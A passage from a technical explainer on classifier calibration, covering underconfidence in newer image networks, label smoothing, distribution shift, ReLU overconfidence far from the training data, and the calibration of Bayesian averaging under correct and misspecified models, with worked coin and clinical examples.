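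Either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first during training. In a theoretical analysis of logistic regression, where weaker regularisation stands in for longer training, calibration error does so in almost all settings where most features are about equally informative. Experiments with image networks showed the same order. Refinement error tends to reach its minimum first when a few good features are hidden among many poor ones, as may happen in genomics.

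### From overconfident to underconfident image models

By 2021, larger and more accurate networks were no longer necessarily worse calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families. The most accurate included Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with a design originally made for language, and MLP-Mixers, which also lack the sliding filters of convolutional networks such as ResNets. Both were well calibrated compared with older networks, before and after temperature scaling.

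Size didn't account for the difference. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs, as had been found in 2017, but a Vision Transformer was better calibrated than a ResNet of the same accuracy. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, didn't account for it either. Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Pretraining on more images made the networks more accurate, but for one of them the ECE after temperature scaling barely changed, at 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. They suspected that architecture was an important cause.

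Some of these comparisons depend on how calibration is measured. When Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for their ResNets, the number of bins affected whether the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated. The ranking of the families was more robust, since the Brier score and log loss gave similar results.

Differences in calibration may also matter less than differences in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can ignore a low-confidence answer for a fixed penalty, for instance by passing the case to a doctor. They compared two ResNets, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty unless the user ignored more than 70 percent of its answers.

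Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, later found underconfidence in newer image networks. They compared three of these (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin). On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate, but their underconfidence gave them higher calibration errors. ConvNeXt was 86.2 percent accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was 81.8 percent accurate with an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was only about 77 percent.

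Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt, the more accurate network, became the better calibrated one too. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error therefore came, again, from logits that were off by a common factor, this time too small. Because fitting one number removes most of the problem and the study covered only six networks, Hekler and colleagues' claim of a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration seems too strong.

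### What might cause underconfidence

Architecture alone is unlikely to explain the underconfidence, because ConvNeXt is convolutional while BEiT and EVA are transformers. The amount of pretraining is also a doubtful explanation. ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer were both pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, which has more than 21,000 classes, but of the two only ConvNeXt was underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list regularisation and the alteration of training images as other possible causes. They did not retrain the networks with and without each factor, so their study can't separate the causes.

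Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, could plausibly make a network underconfident. It softens the training labels so that, with $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\epsilon$, the true class gets a target of $1-\epsilon+\epsilon/K$ instead of 1, and every other class gets $\epsilon/K$ instead of 0. The training loss is then lowest at a finite margin, even if the network classifies every training example correctly. With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.2, the target for the true class is 90 percent and the best training margin is 2.2. If the network has the same margin on new cases, it reports 90 percent confidence in each prediction, so it is perfectly calibrated if 90 percent of its predictions are correct and underconfident if 97 percent are.

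Mixing training images also discourages extreme confidence. A developer might blend 70 percent of a cat photograph with 30 percent of a dog photograph and label the result in the same proportions. Extreme confidence in either class then raises the training loss.

If this account is right, more accurate networks should need less smoothing. Wang, Feng and Zhang found this pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). As they enlarged the training set, accuracy rose and the smoothing strength that gave the lowest ECE fell. A smoothing strength that suits a less accurate network could therefore make a more accurate one underconfident. This fits Hekler and colleagues' results, although it doesn't prove that smoothing caused them.

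Wang and colleagues also found a drawback of label smoothing. The table shows their results for a 32-layer ResNet, averaged over five runs.

| Data and training | ECE before scaling | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary labels | 6.4% | 2.51 | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed labels | 2.7% | 0.96 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary labels | 19.5% | 2.19 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, smoothed labels | 2.3% | 1.04 | 1.4% |

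Label smoothing greatly improved calibration before temperature scaling, but after scaling, the network trained with ordinary labels was better calibrated on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues argue that smoothing brings average confidence into line with average accuracy but loses information about which examples are hard. Two other penalties on high confidence gave similar results in most cases. The comparison is a little unfair to these methods because Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each one based on ECE before scaling, and a different strength might have given better calibration after scaling.

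Other evidence on such training methods is also mixed. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, list label smoothing, image mixing, weight decay and early stopping among the common remedies for overconfidence, but cite a dozen papers with negative results for this family of methods. They attribute the disagreement to the lack of a direct theoretical link between these methods and calibration error. This explanation seems right, because penalizing confidence only lowers it, and whether that improves calibration depends on how accurate the network is.

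Not all networks trained today are underconfident. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) trained 101-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100 without pretraining. The average test log loss was 2.98, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.78. Their own method, which gives the last layer a smaller learning rate than the rest of the network, lowered the loss to 1.08 without held-out data for recalibration. Part of the gain came from accuracy, which rose from 65 to 70 percent. On CIFAR-10, their method did about as well as temperature scaling.

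Training usually stops well short of the minimum of the training loss, so a neural network's confidence depends on the path of training. Changing the training alone can therefore improve calibration.

### When the inputs change

Temperature scaling assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out data. After deployment, cameras get dirty, hospitals buy different scanners, and the mix of cases changes. Researchers call such changes distribution shift. Accuracy then usually falls, and confidence tends to fall by less.

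Hekler and colleagues tested their six networks on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. They made 95 of these by applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and heavy image compression, at five levels of severity each. The other two were ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them.

The older networks became more overconfident as the corruption got worse. The newer ones also became less accurate, but their calibration error fell. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. The simplest explanation is that the newer networks started out underconfident, so a shift towards overconfidence improved their calibration. Their lower calibration error under shift is therefore partly luck, but Hekler and colleagues also found a real advantage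 in that the newer networks' confidence moved less relative to their accuracy.

Recalibration can remove this protection. Suppose a network is 86 percent accurate on clear photographs, with an average confidence of 77 percent, and 60 percent accurate on badly corrupted ones, with an average confidence of 58 percent. Temperature scaling fitted to the clear photographs raises average confidence on them to 86 percent, but it also raises average confidence on the corrupted ones to perhaps 68 percent. The network goes from 2 points underconfident on corrupted photographs to 8 points overconfident.

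At the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and the three other recalibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried also made its calibration worse. Recalibration hurt EVA even on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is mild. ConvNeXt improved on ImageNet-V2 but got worse on ImageNet-A. ResNet and the Vision Transformer, which began overconfident, improved on both. Recalibration on clean data is thus much safer for an overconfident network than for an underconfident one. After recalibration, the newer networks still had lower calibration errors than the older ones, including under severe shifts.

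Kalampalikis and colleagues found that a method can be the best on familiar images and lose its lead on corrupted ones. They measured the log loss of their ResNets on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.98 | 5.70 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.78 | 3.32 |
| Label smoothing | 1.58 | 2.54 |
| Slower last layer | 1.08 | 2.88 |

On corrupted images, the uncorrected network was right 46 percent of the time, but its log loss was higher than 4.61, the loss from giving each of the 100 classes the same probability. Temperature scaling helped because the network was so overconfident, but label smoothing did better.

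Calibration results on web photographs may not carry over to other fields. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (BEiT and the Vision Transformer) on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated on all four, whereas Minderer and colleagues had found the best calibration on ImageNet in networks without convolutions. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin photographs, calibration error rose with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The newer networks' calibration on ImageNet therefore seems to depend on how developers train them, and perhaps on how closely the pretraining images match the task. Anyone planning to use a network on medical images should measure its calibration on such images, both clean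 and degraded.

### Certainty far from the training data

When an input differs so much from the training data that no class is right, a classifier should ideally give all classes similar probabilities. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, instead give one class a high probability.

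A ReLU network passes values between its layers through the function $\max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

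$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest slope $v_k^\top x$ pulls further and further ahead of the others, so its probability approaches 1.

The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very mild condition for a normally trained network. Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect. Dividing the logits by 2, for example, halves their slopes, so the network reaches a given confidence about twice as far out.

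A different design avoids the problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Every bump is close to zero far from all the examples $x_l$, so the classes have nearly equal logits and nearly equal probabilities. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from the network's design and is not common to all classifiers.

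The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and $\alpha$ can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9 percent. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95 percent on 99.9 percent of the images.

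The problem also occurred with ordinary photographs. The same CIFAR-10 network averaged 95 percent confidence on its own test set, where it was right 91 percent of the time. It still averaged 80 percent confidence on photographs of house numbers, although every answer was wrong because CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles.

Hein and colleagues reduced this confidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers on them. For each noise image, the method searches nearby for the version on which the network is most confident, and trains on that one. The network's confidence on house numbers, which look very different from the CIFAR-10 training images, fell from 80 to 26 percent with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But its confidence stayed at 76 percent on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar to the training images but show classes of object the network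 had not learned.

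## How averaging over models changes confidence

When a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, the maximum likelihood estimate of its chance of heads is 100 percent. The plug-in prediction for the next toss is therefore certain heads, and a single tail would make its log loss infinite. A Bayesian might start from a uniform prior, in which every chance of heads $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Three heads have a likelihood of $\theta^3$, so the posterior density is $4\theta^3$, and the average chance of heads is

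$$\int_0^1 \theta \cdot 4\theta^3\, d\theta = \frac{4}{5}.$$

The Bayesian prediction is only 80 percent because coins with, say, a 70 percent chance of heads also produce three heads fairly often.

The 80 percent figure is exactly right if the coins come from the prior. If a factory makes coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that land heads three times in a row is $\int_0^1 \theta^3 d\theta = 1/4$, and the share that do so four times is $\int_0^1 \theta^4 d\theta = 1/5$. Out of 1,000 coins, about 250 start with three heads, and about 200 of those, or 80 percent, land heads again.

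After $r$ heads in $n$ tosses, the same calculation gives $(r+1)/(n+2)$. With three tosses, the four possible counts are equally common:

| Heads in three tosses | Plug-in chance of heads | Averaged chance of heads | How often heads comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who always bets on whichever outcome has been more common so far is right 70 percent of the time. The average confidence is 70 percent for the averaged predictions and 83 percent for the plug-in predictions.

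### What the guarantee covers

The argument works for any classifier that computes its posterior exactly. Let nature draw the parameters $\phi$ from the prior, then generate the training data $D$ and a new case with input $x$ and label $y$ from the assumed likelihood. As in the Bayes-optimal classifier of Clarté and colleagues, the posterior average $q_k$ is then the probability that $y = k$ given $x$ and $D$, so

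$$\Pr(y = k \mid q_k = q) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(y = k \mid x, D) \,\big|\, q_k = q\bigr] = q.$$

Grouping cases by the whole list of probabilities gives the same result, so the classifier has whole-vector calibration for a training set of any size. But Cohen and colleagues note that this holds only if the model is well specified.

Statisticians use the same fact to check their software. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The tester draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from that parameter, computes the posterior and records the share of posterior draws below the parameter's true value. If the computation is exact, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many repetitions.

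The calibration guarantee holds on average over tasks drawn from the prior, and it can fail over other collections of tasks. Cai and colleagues found that, in a simple model with one normally distributed parameter, exact posterior intervals were calibrated over parameter values drawn from the prior, but generally not over values drawn from the posterior for one observed dataset.

A prior-data fitted network learns from many simulated datasets, each generated by a mechanism drawn from a prior, which is the kind of collection the guarantee assumes. The network learns to predict a held-out outcome from the rest of its dataset. In *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026) explain that the expected log loss is lowest when the prediction equals the posterior average. A perfectly trained network would therefore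 be calibrated across the simulated datasets. But a user usually has one real dataset with one fixed truth behind it, and Melnychuk and colleagues show that a method can be optimal on average over the prior and still converge slowly to a particular truth.

The coins show that Bayesian predictions can be biased when the true probability is fixed. If a coin has a 7 percent chance of heads, the plug-in prediction after ten tosses averages 7 percent, while the Bayesian prediction averages 14 percent. Coins that rarely land tails have the opposite error, so the errors cancel across the factory, but not for someone who tosses only this coin.

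After three heads, the Bayesian gives each of the next 1,000 tosses an 80 percent chance of heads, but all of them come from the same coin. Among coins that start with three heads, the middle 90 percent have a chance of heads between 47 and 99 percent. A classifier that stops learning after training is in a similar position, so a large test set from a single task can show miscalibration even in an exact Bayesian classifier with the right prior. Recalibrating it on new labelled cases does not contradict the theory, since those cases are more data about that task.

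### Why averaging lowers confidence

Let model $i$ have posterior weight $w_i$ and give class $k$ a probability of $p_{ik}$. Within each model, no class has a higher probability than that model's own confidence score. Averaging preserves this, whichever class comes out on top:

$$\max_k \sum_i w_i\, p_{ik} \;\le\; \sum_i w_i \max_k p_{ik}.$$

The confidence of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average confidence of the models. The two are equal only if all the models share a top class. If two equally weighted models both predict "yes", with 90 and 70 percent confidence, the averaged prediction has a confidence of 80 percent. If the second model instead predicts "no" with 70 percent confidence, the averaged prediction gives "yes" only 60 percent.

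This inequality compares the averaged prediction with the models being averaged, and the plug-in prediction may come from a model with unusually low confidence. Suppose the most probable parameter setting has a posterior weight of 40 percent and gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent, while two other settings have weights of 30 percent each and give "yes" probabilities of 90 and 95 percent. The plug-in confidence is 60 percent, but the averaged confidence is about 80 percent. Averaging usually lowers confidence compared with a plug-in prediction, but it can raise confidence when the posterior is skewed.

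For a logistic model the reversal can't happen if the posterior for the logit is symmetric around its mean $m$, as a normal distribution is. Every logit $m+t$ then has an equally plausible partner $m-t$, and the two probabilities average

$$\frac{\sigma(m+t)+\sigma(m-t)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sinh m}{\cosh m + \cosh t},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At $t=0$ the right side equals the plug-in probability $\sigma(m)$. As $t$ grows, $\cosh t$ grows and the fraction shrinks towards zero. Each pair therefore lies between the plug-in probability and 50 percent, and so does the average over all pairs. If $m$ is negative, so is $\sinh m$, and averaging raises the probability towards 50 percent instead. The patient with equally plausible logits of 1 and 5 is a single such pair, with $m=3$ and $t=2$, whose average is 86 percent instead of 95. Sadatsafavi and Riley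 describe this pull towards 50 percent correctly, but the inequality they print for positive logits has the wrong sign.

### MacKay's approximation

The average over a normally distributed logit has no exact formula. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, called the effect of averaging a "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs. A simple approximation that now carries his name gives the moderated probability:

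$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logit $z$. The derivation replaces the logistic curve with a normal distribution function that has the same slope at zero. Averaging that function over a normal distribution gives a flatter function of the same kind, which the last step turns back into a logistic curve.

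If the logit has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the denominator is about 1.6. Dividing by it reduces the logit from 3 to 1.87 and the probability from 95 to about 87 percent. Numerical integration also gives 87 percent. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 4, the approximation gives 75 percent.

The denominator acts like a temperature that varies with the input. If two patients both have a logit of 3, ordinary temperature scaling gives them the same corrected risk, but averaging gives a lower risk to the one whose logit is less certain, perhaps because the training data contain few similar people. Averaging can therefore change which patients rank as most at risk, so it can change the refinement error as well as the calibration error. With two classes, it never changes the predicted label, because the corrected logit keeps its sign.

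### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network becomes certain of its answer as an input moves far from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) that, with two classes, a normal distribution over the weights limits this effect, even if it covers only the last layer's weights.

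Far enough out, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the last layer's features by about ten. The mean logit then grows tenfold, but so does its standard deviation. A logit with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 becomes one with mean 30 and standard deviation 20. The plug-in confidence rises from 95 to practically 100 percent, while MacKay's formula gives a rise from 87 to 92 percent and no further increase at greater distances. In the theorem, the limit is at most

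$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the last layer's weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is their smallest variance in any direction. At such distances nearly every plausible set of weights gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the averaged probability is roughly the share of them that favour the class.

In their experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which centres a normal distribution on the fitted weights and takes its spread from the curvature of the training loss. It needs no retraining. They trained networks to distinguish two similar classes from each dataset, then measured average confidence on ordinary test images and on images of random noise multiplied by 100:

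| Source of the two classes | Test images, single fit | Test images, averaged | Noise, single fit | Noise, temperature scaling | Noise, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 50.6% |
| House numbers | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 95.9% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

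Averaging brought confidence on noise images close to the ideal 50 percent. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images by 19 to 28 percentage points. For handwritten digits, confidence after averaging was 79 percent, which is almost certainly too low because networks rarely misread them. A wider prior reduces confidence more because it leaves more uncertainty about the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width partly by rewarding low confidence on noise images, which favours averaging in this comparison.

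The theorem covers only two classes, and the results with more classes were less consistent. For ten-class CIFAR-10, last-layer averaging lowered confidence on scaled noise from 98.7 to 17.4 percent. For ten handwritten digits, it lowered confidence only from 100.0 to 99.9 percent, while a more detailed approximation over all layers lowered it to 55.6 percent. A limit below 100 percent prevents complete certainty, but the limit may still be far above 50 percent. The abstract's claim that being "a bit Bayesian" is sufficient for calibrated uncertainty is therefore too strong.

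Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) address this remaining overconfidence in a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They explain that the variance of the logit in an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network grows with the square of the distance from the data. They add infinitely many features, which makes it grow with the cube instead. The logit's standard deviation then grows faster than its mean, so confidence falls towards 50 percent far from the data but barely changes near them.

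### Predicting deaths after a heart attack

Sadatsafavi and Riley tested whether averaging helps with a real population and ordinary inputs, using data from GUSTO-I, a trial of emergency treatments for heart attacks. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7 percent) died within 30 days. They drew 500 samples each of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients, and fitted a logistic regression to each sample with seven predictors, such as age and pulse. For each fit, they compared the plug-in risk with the posterior mean on the patients outside the sample.

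Their main measure was net benefit, which counts the patients who rightly receive treatment and subtracts those who receive it needlessly, weighted by the harm that the treatment threshold implies. They then estimated how many training patients the plug-in method would need to match the posterior mean. These are the results for a threshold of 2 percent:

| Prior on the coefficients | Posterior mean from 250 | From 500 | From 1,000 |
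|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (no shrinkage) | 520 | 836 | 1,392 |
| Jeffreys (mild, fixed shrinkage) | 327 | 563 | 1,132 |
| Log-F (strength set by the user) | 401 | 627 | 1,120 |
| Gaussian (strength estimated from the data) | 295 | 559 | 1,078 |

Under the Jeffreys prior, averaging with 250 patients gave the same gain as 77 extra patients. The gain was larger under the flat prior because unpenalised plug-in predictions were so poor. With 250 patients, their standardised net benefit was −0.019, which is worse than the better of treating everyone and treating no one. Averaging raised it to 0.022. But plug-in predictions under the Jeffreys prior reached 0.014, so that prior's mild penalty provided most of the improvement without averaging.

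Averaging also improved the calibration slope, which is the best multiplier for the logits and is ideally 1. Under the flat prior, the plug-in slope was far from 1, and the posterior mean's slope was closer.

However, the average prediction got worse, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths moved away from 1. An unpenalised logistic regression predicts exactly as many deaths as occurred in its training sample. Most heart-attack patients have a risk far below 50 percent, so averaging raises most predictions, and the model predicts too many deaths. Exact Bayesian averaging has no such bias over tasks drawn from its prior, but GUSTO-I is a single population with low mortality, like the coin that rarely lands heads. Sadatsafavi and Riley accept this bias in exchange for better individual predictions. That seems reasonable for treatment decisions, but a hospital using the model to forecast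 total deaths should correct the average first.

Sadatsafavi and Riley also ran 4,500 simulations with artificial data. With the smallest samples, averaging moved the ratio about 0.05 further from 1 and the slope about 0.05 closer to 1. The posterior mean again had a higher net benefit than the plug-in prediction at low thresholds, but a slightly lower one at the highest threshold. This is possible because the argument for the posterior mean relies on the posterior being correct, and none of the priors matched the distribution that generated the true coefficients.

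The choice of prior can change an individual patient's estimated risk more than averaging does. In one sample of 500 patients, a 61-year-old had a plug-in risk of 3.2 percent and a posterior mean of 3.6 percent under the flat prior, compared with 4.4 and 4.8 percent under the Gaussian prior.

### Why Bayesians expect to be calibrated

The guarantee for tasks drawn from a prior has a counterpart for a single long series of forecasts. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day after learning what happened on all previous days. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts come from conditioning one probability distribution on what is known so far. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of passing a strict calibration test: on any set of days selected before their outcomes are known, the difference between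 the frequency of rain and the average forecast will shrink to zero if the set grows without limit.

The proof uses the difference between outcome and forecast. Given everything known beforehand, the forecaster's expected value for this difference is zero. The errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. The average error over $n$ selected days then has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Dawid used a convergence theorem for such sequences to show that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the average error converging to zero.

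Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that forecasters who know all previous outcomes always expect to be calibrated, while forecasters who don't know them expect it only under a further condition. For example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior who had to forecast every toss of a coin in advance would give heads a 50 percent chance each time, but would consider all long-run frequencies of heads equally likely, and so would not expect to be calibrated.

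Dawid saw his theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. The forecaster's certainty comes from the same distribution as the forecasts, so it is not evidence that they fit the actual weather. If it rains on 80 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, a coherent forecaster has to regard this as a fluke, however long it continues. Correcting later forecasts for it would be incoherent. Dawid's answer was to treat one's own probabilities as tentatively as a statistical system built by someone else, and to revise or replace them when they fail. In a published comment, Joseph Kadane saw less of a paradox, because coherence requires only that beliefs fit together. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, but will soon be wrong.

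No choice of prior can guarantee calibration. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, imagined weather that depends on the forecast. For example, it rains with probability 80 percent whenever the forecast is 30 percent, and with probability 20 percent whenever the forecast is 80 percent. Every forecaster is miscalibrated in such a world. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, went further and proved that any forecasting method is calibrated only on a topologically negligible set of sequences. Neither result is as damaging as it sounds, because typical sequences in Belot's topological sense have no stable long-run frequency at all, and real weather does not respond to forecasts. Belot also grants that his result creates no special problem for a practical statistician.

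The theorem is useful in practice when the model includes the true process and the prior doesn't exclude it. Dawid explains that, under mild conditions, the posterior then converges on the truth, and the forecasts become calibrated in fact as well as in the forecaster's opinion. For a coin with independent tosses, $(r+1)/(n+2)$ approaches the true chance of heads, whatever that chance is.

But ordinary calibration is a weak check on such a model. For example, a coin that repeats its last result 90 percent of the time still lands heads on half of all tosses, so forecasts from the same formula settle at 50 percent and look calibrated. A tester who checks only the tosses that follow a head finds heads 90 percent of the time.

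## When the Bayesian model or prior is wrong

Bayesian averaging is guaranteed to be calibrated only if the likelihood describes how the labels arise, the prior matches the population of tasks, and the posterior is exact. Bayesian neural networks fail the third condition, but even an exact posterior can be badly calibrated if the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

### A prior that doesn't match the tasks

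Suppose the coin factory makes only fair coins. After three heads, a forecaster with a uniform prior gives heads an 80 percent chance, but the next toss is heads only half the time. Over all sequences of three tosses, this forecaster's confidence in the more common side averages 65 percent, while its accuracy is 50 percent. Plug-in predictions are even more overconfident, with an average confidence of 75 percent.

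Now suppose half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Whichever side comes up three times will always come up again, so the Bayesian prediction of 80 percent is too low and the plug-in prediction of 100 percent is right. The uniform prior gives lopsided coins more probability than their share of the first factory's coins, and less than their share of the second's. A wrong prior can therefore cause overconfidence or underconfidence, and averaging is sometimes worse than plugging in.

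### When data outweigh the prior

In the formula $(r+1)/(n+2)$, the uniform prior has the same effect as two extra tosses, one heads and one tails. This hardly matters after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, when the forecaster's confidence averages about 51 percent. Most other priors would lead to nearly the same forecast, but a prior that rules out the truth would not. A forecaster who is certain that every coin lands heads at least 60 percent of the time will never report a probability of heads below 60 percent.

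The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this to other models. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews its conditions. The model must be correct and smooth, with a fixed number of parameters, and the prior must be continuous and positive around the true values. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution,

$$p(\phi \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat\phi,\ \tfrac{1}{n} I^{-1}\right),$$

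where $\hat\phi$ is the maximum likelihood estimate and $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks per example. The prior has dropped out. The variance also matches the amount by which $\hat\phi$ varies from one dataset to another, so an interval with 95 percent of the posterior probability contains the true value in about 95 percent of datasets.

The theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, so it is little help when there are about as many parameters as examples. For example, suppose the clinic estimates a separate risk for each group of ten patients, although everyone's true risk is 50 percent. With a uniform prior on each risk, the averaged predictions have a mean confidence of 60 percent, barely better than the plug-in figure of 62 percent. Enrolling more groups doesn't help, because each new group adds another parameter.

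Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that modern machine learning usually has at best about as many training examples as parameters. They simulated a linear regression with 20 coefficients and 30 training examples. They drew the true coefficients from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, gave the model the correct noise variance, and tried 21 priors centred on values from −10 to 10. Because the model predicts a number rather than a class, they measured how often its 90 percent prediction intervals contained the outcome.

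The intervals never reached 90 percent coverage, and coverage fell to about 50 percent for priors far from zero. The intervals had the same width under every prior. In this kind of model, the posterior's spread doesn't depend on the outcomes, so it can't widen when the outcomes contradict the prior. *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem* (2019) similarly warns that, in models with very many parameters, posterior intervals become unreliable once the squared bias exceeds the variance of the estimate.

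The shortfall for the prior centred on zero is puzzling because that prior was a little wider than the true spread of the coefficients, so exact intervals should have covered slightly more than 90 percent of outcomes on average. Melev and Kauermann computed the intervals numerically and averaged ten runs, so approximation error or chance may be responsible. The drop to 50 percent is much too large for these to explain.

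### Certainty about the least bad model

More data can't fix a wrong likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example. A forecaster believes that a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time and considers both equally likely, but the true figure is 60 percent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80 percent model by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 30 heads and 20 tails, the odds are about a million to one. The forecaster now gives heads an 80 percent chance, which is 20 points too high, and further tosses tend to strengthen this belief.

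The same thing happens in larger models. The likelihood falls exponentially with the total log loss, so even a small difference in average loss between two settings produces a very large likelihood ratio given enough examples. Under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the setting with the lowest expected log loss. For the coin, this is the 80 percent model, whose expected loss per toss is 0.78, compared with 1.05 for the 20 percent model. As the posterior concentrates, epistemic uncertainty, in the sense of disagreement between plausible models, vanishes even though the favored model is still wrong.

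The posterior probability of one model can approach 1 even when both models are equally bad. If the coin is fair, neither model is better than the other, but after 100 tosses there is more than a one-in-three chance that the posterior odds favor one of them by at least a million to one.

A classifier can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others for the same reason. Suppose a blood marker is low, medium or high in equal numbers of patients. The actual risk of illness is 20 percent at the first two levels and 80 percent at the third, but a logistic regression assumes that the logit rises by equal steps. With unlimited data, it settles on these values:

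| Marker | Actual risk | Fitted risk | Confidence in the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 12% | 88% | 80% |
| Medium | 20% | 37% | 63% | 80% |
| High | 80% | 72% | 72% | 80% |

With 1,000 patients at each level, the posterior standard deviation of each risk is only about 1 percentage point, although the fitted risk for the medium group is 17 points too high. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can't help, because the fit already has the lowest log loss of any straight line in the logits, and both methods only replace one straight line with another.

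### Intervals of the wrong width

Even where the posterior is centred on a useful value, a wrong model can give it the wrong width. Let $H$ be the average curvature of the log loss at the best parameters and $V$ the variance of its gradient from one example to another. According to Bochkina, the posterior covariance approaches $H^{-1}/n$, while the estimate actually varies between datasets with covariance

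$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,H^{-1} V H^{-1},$$

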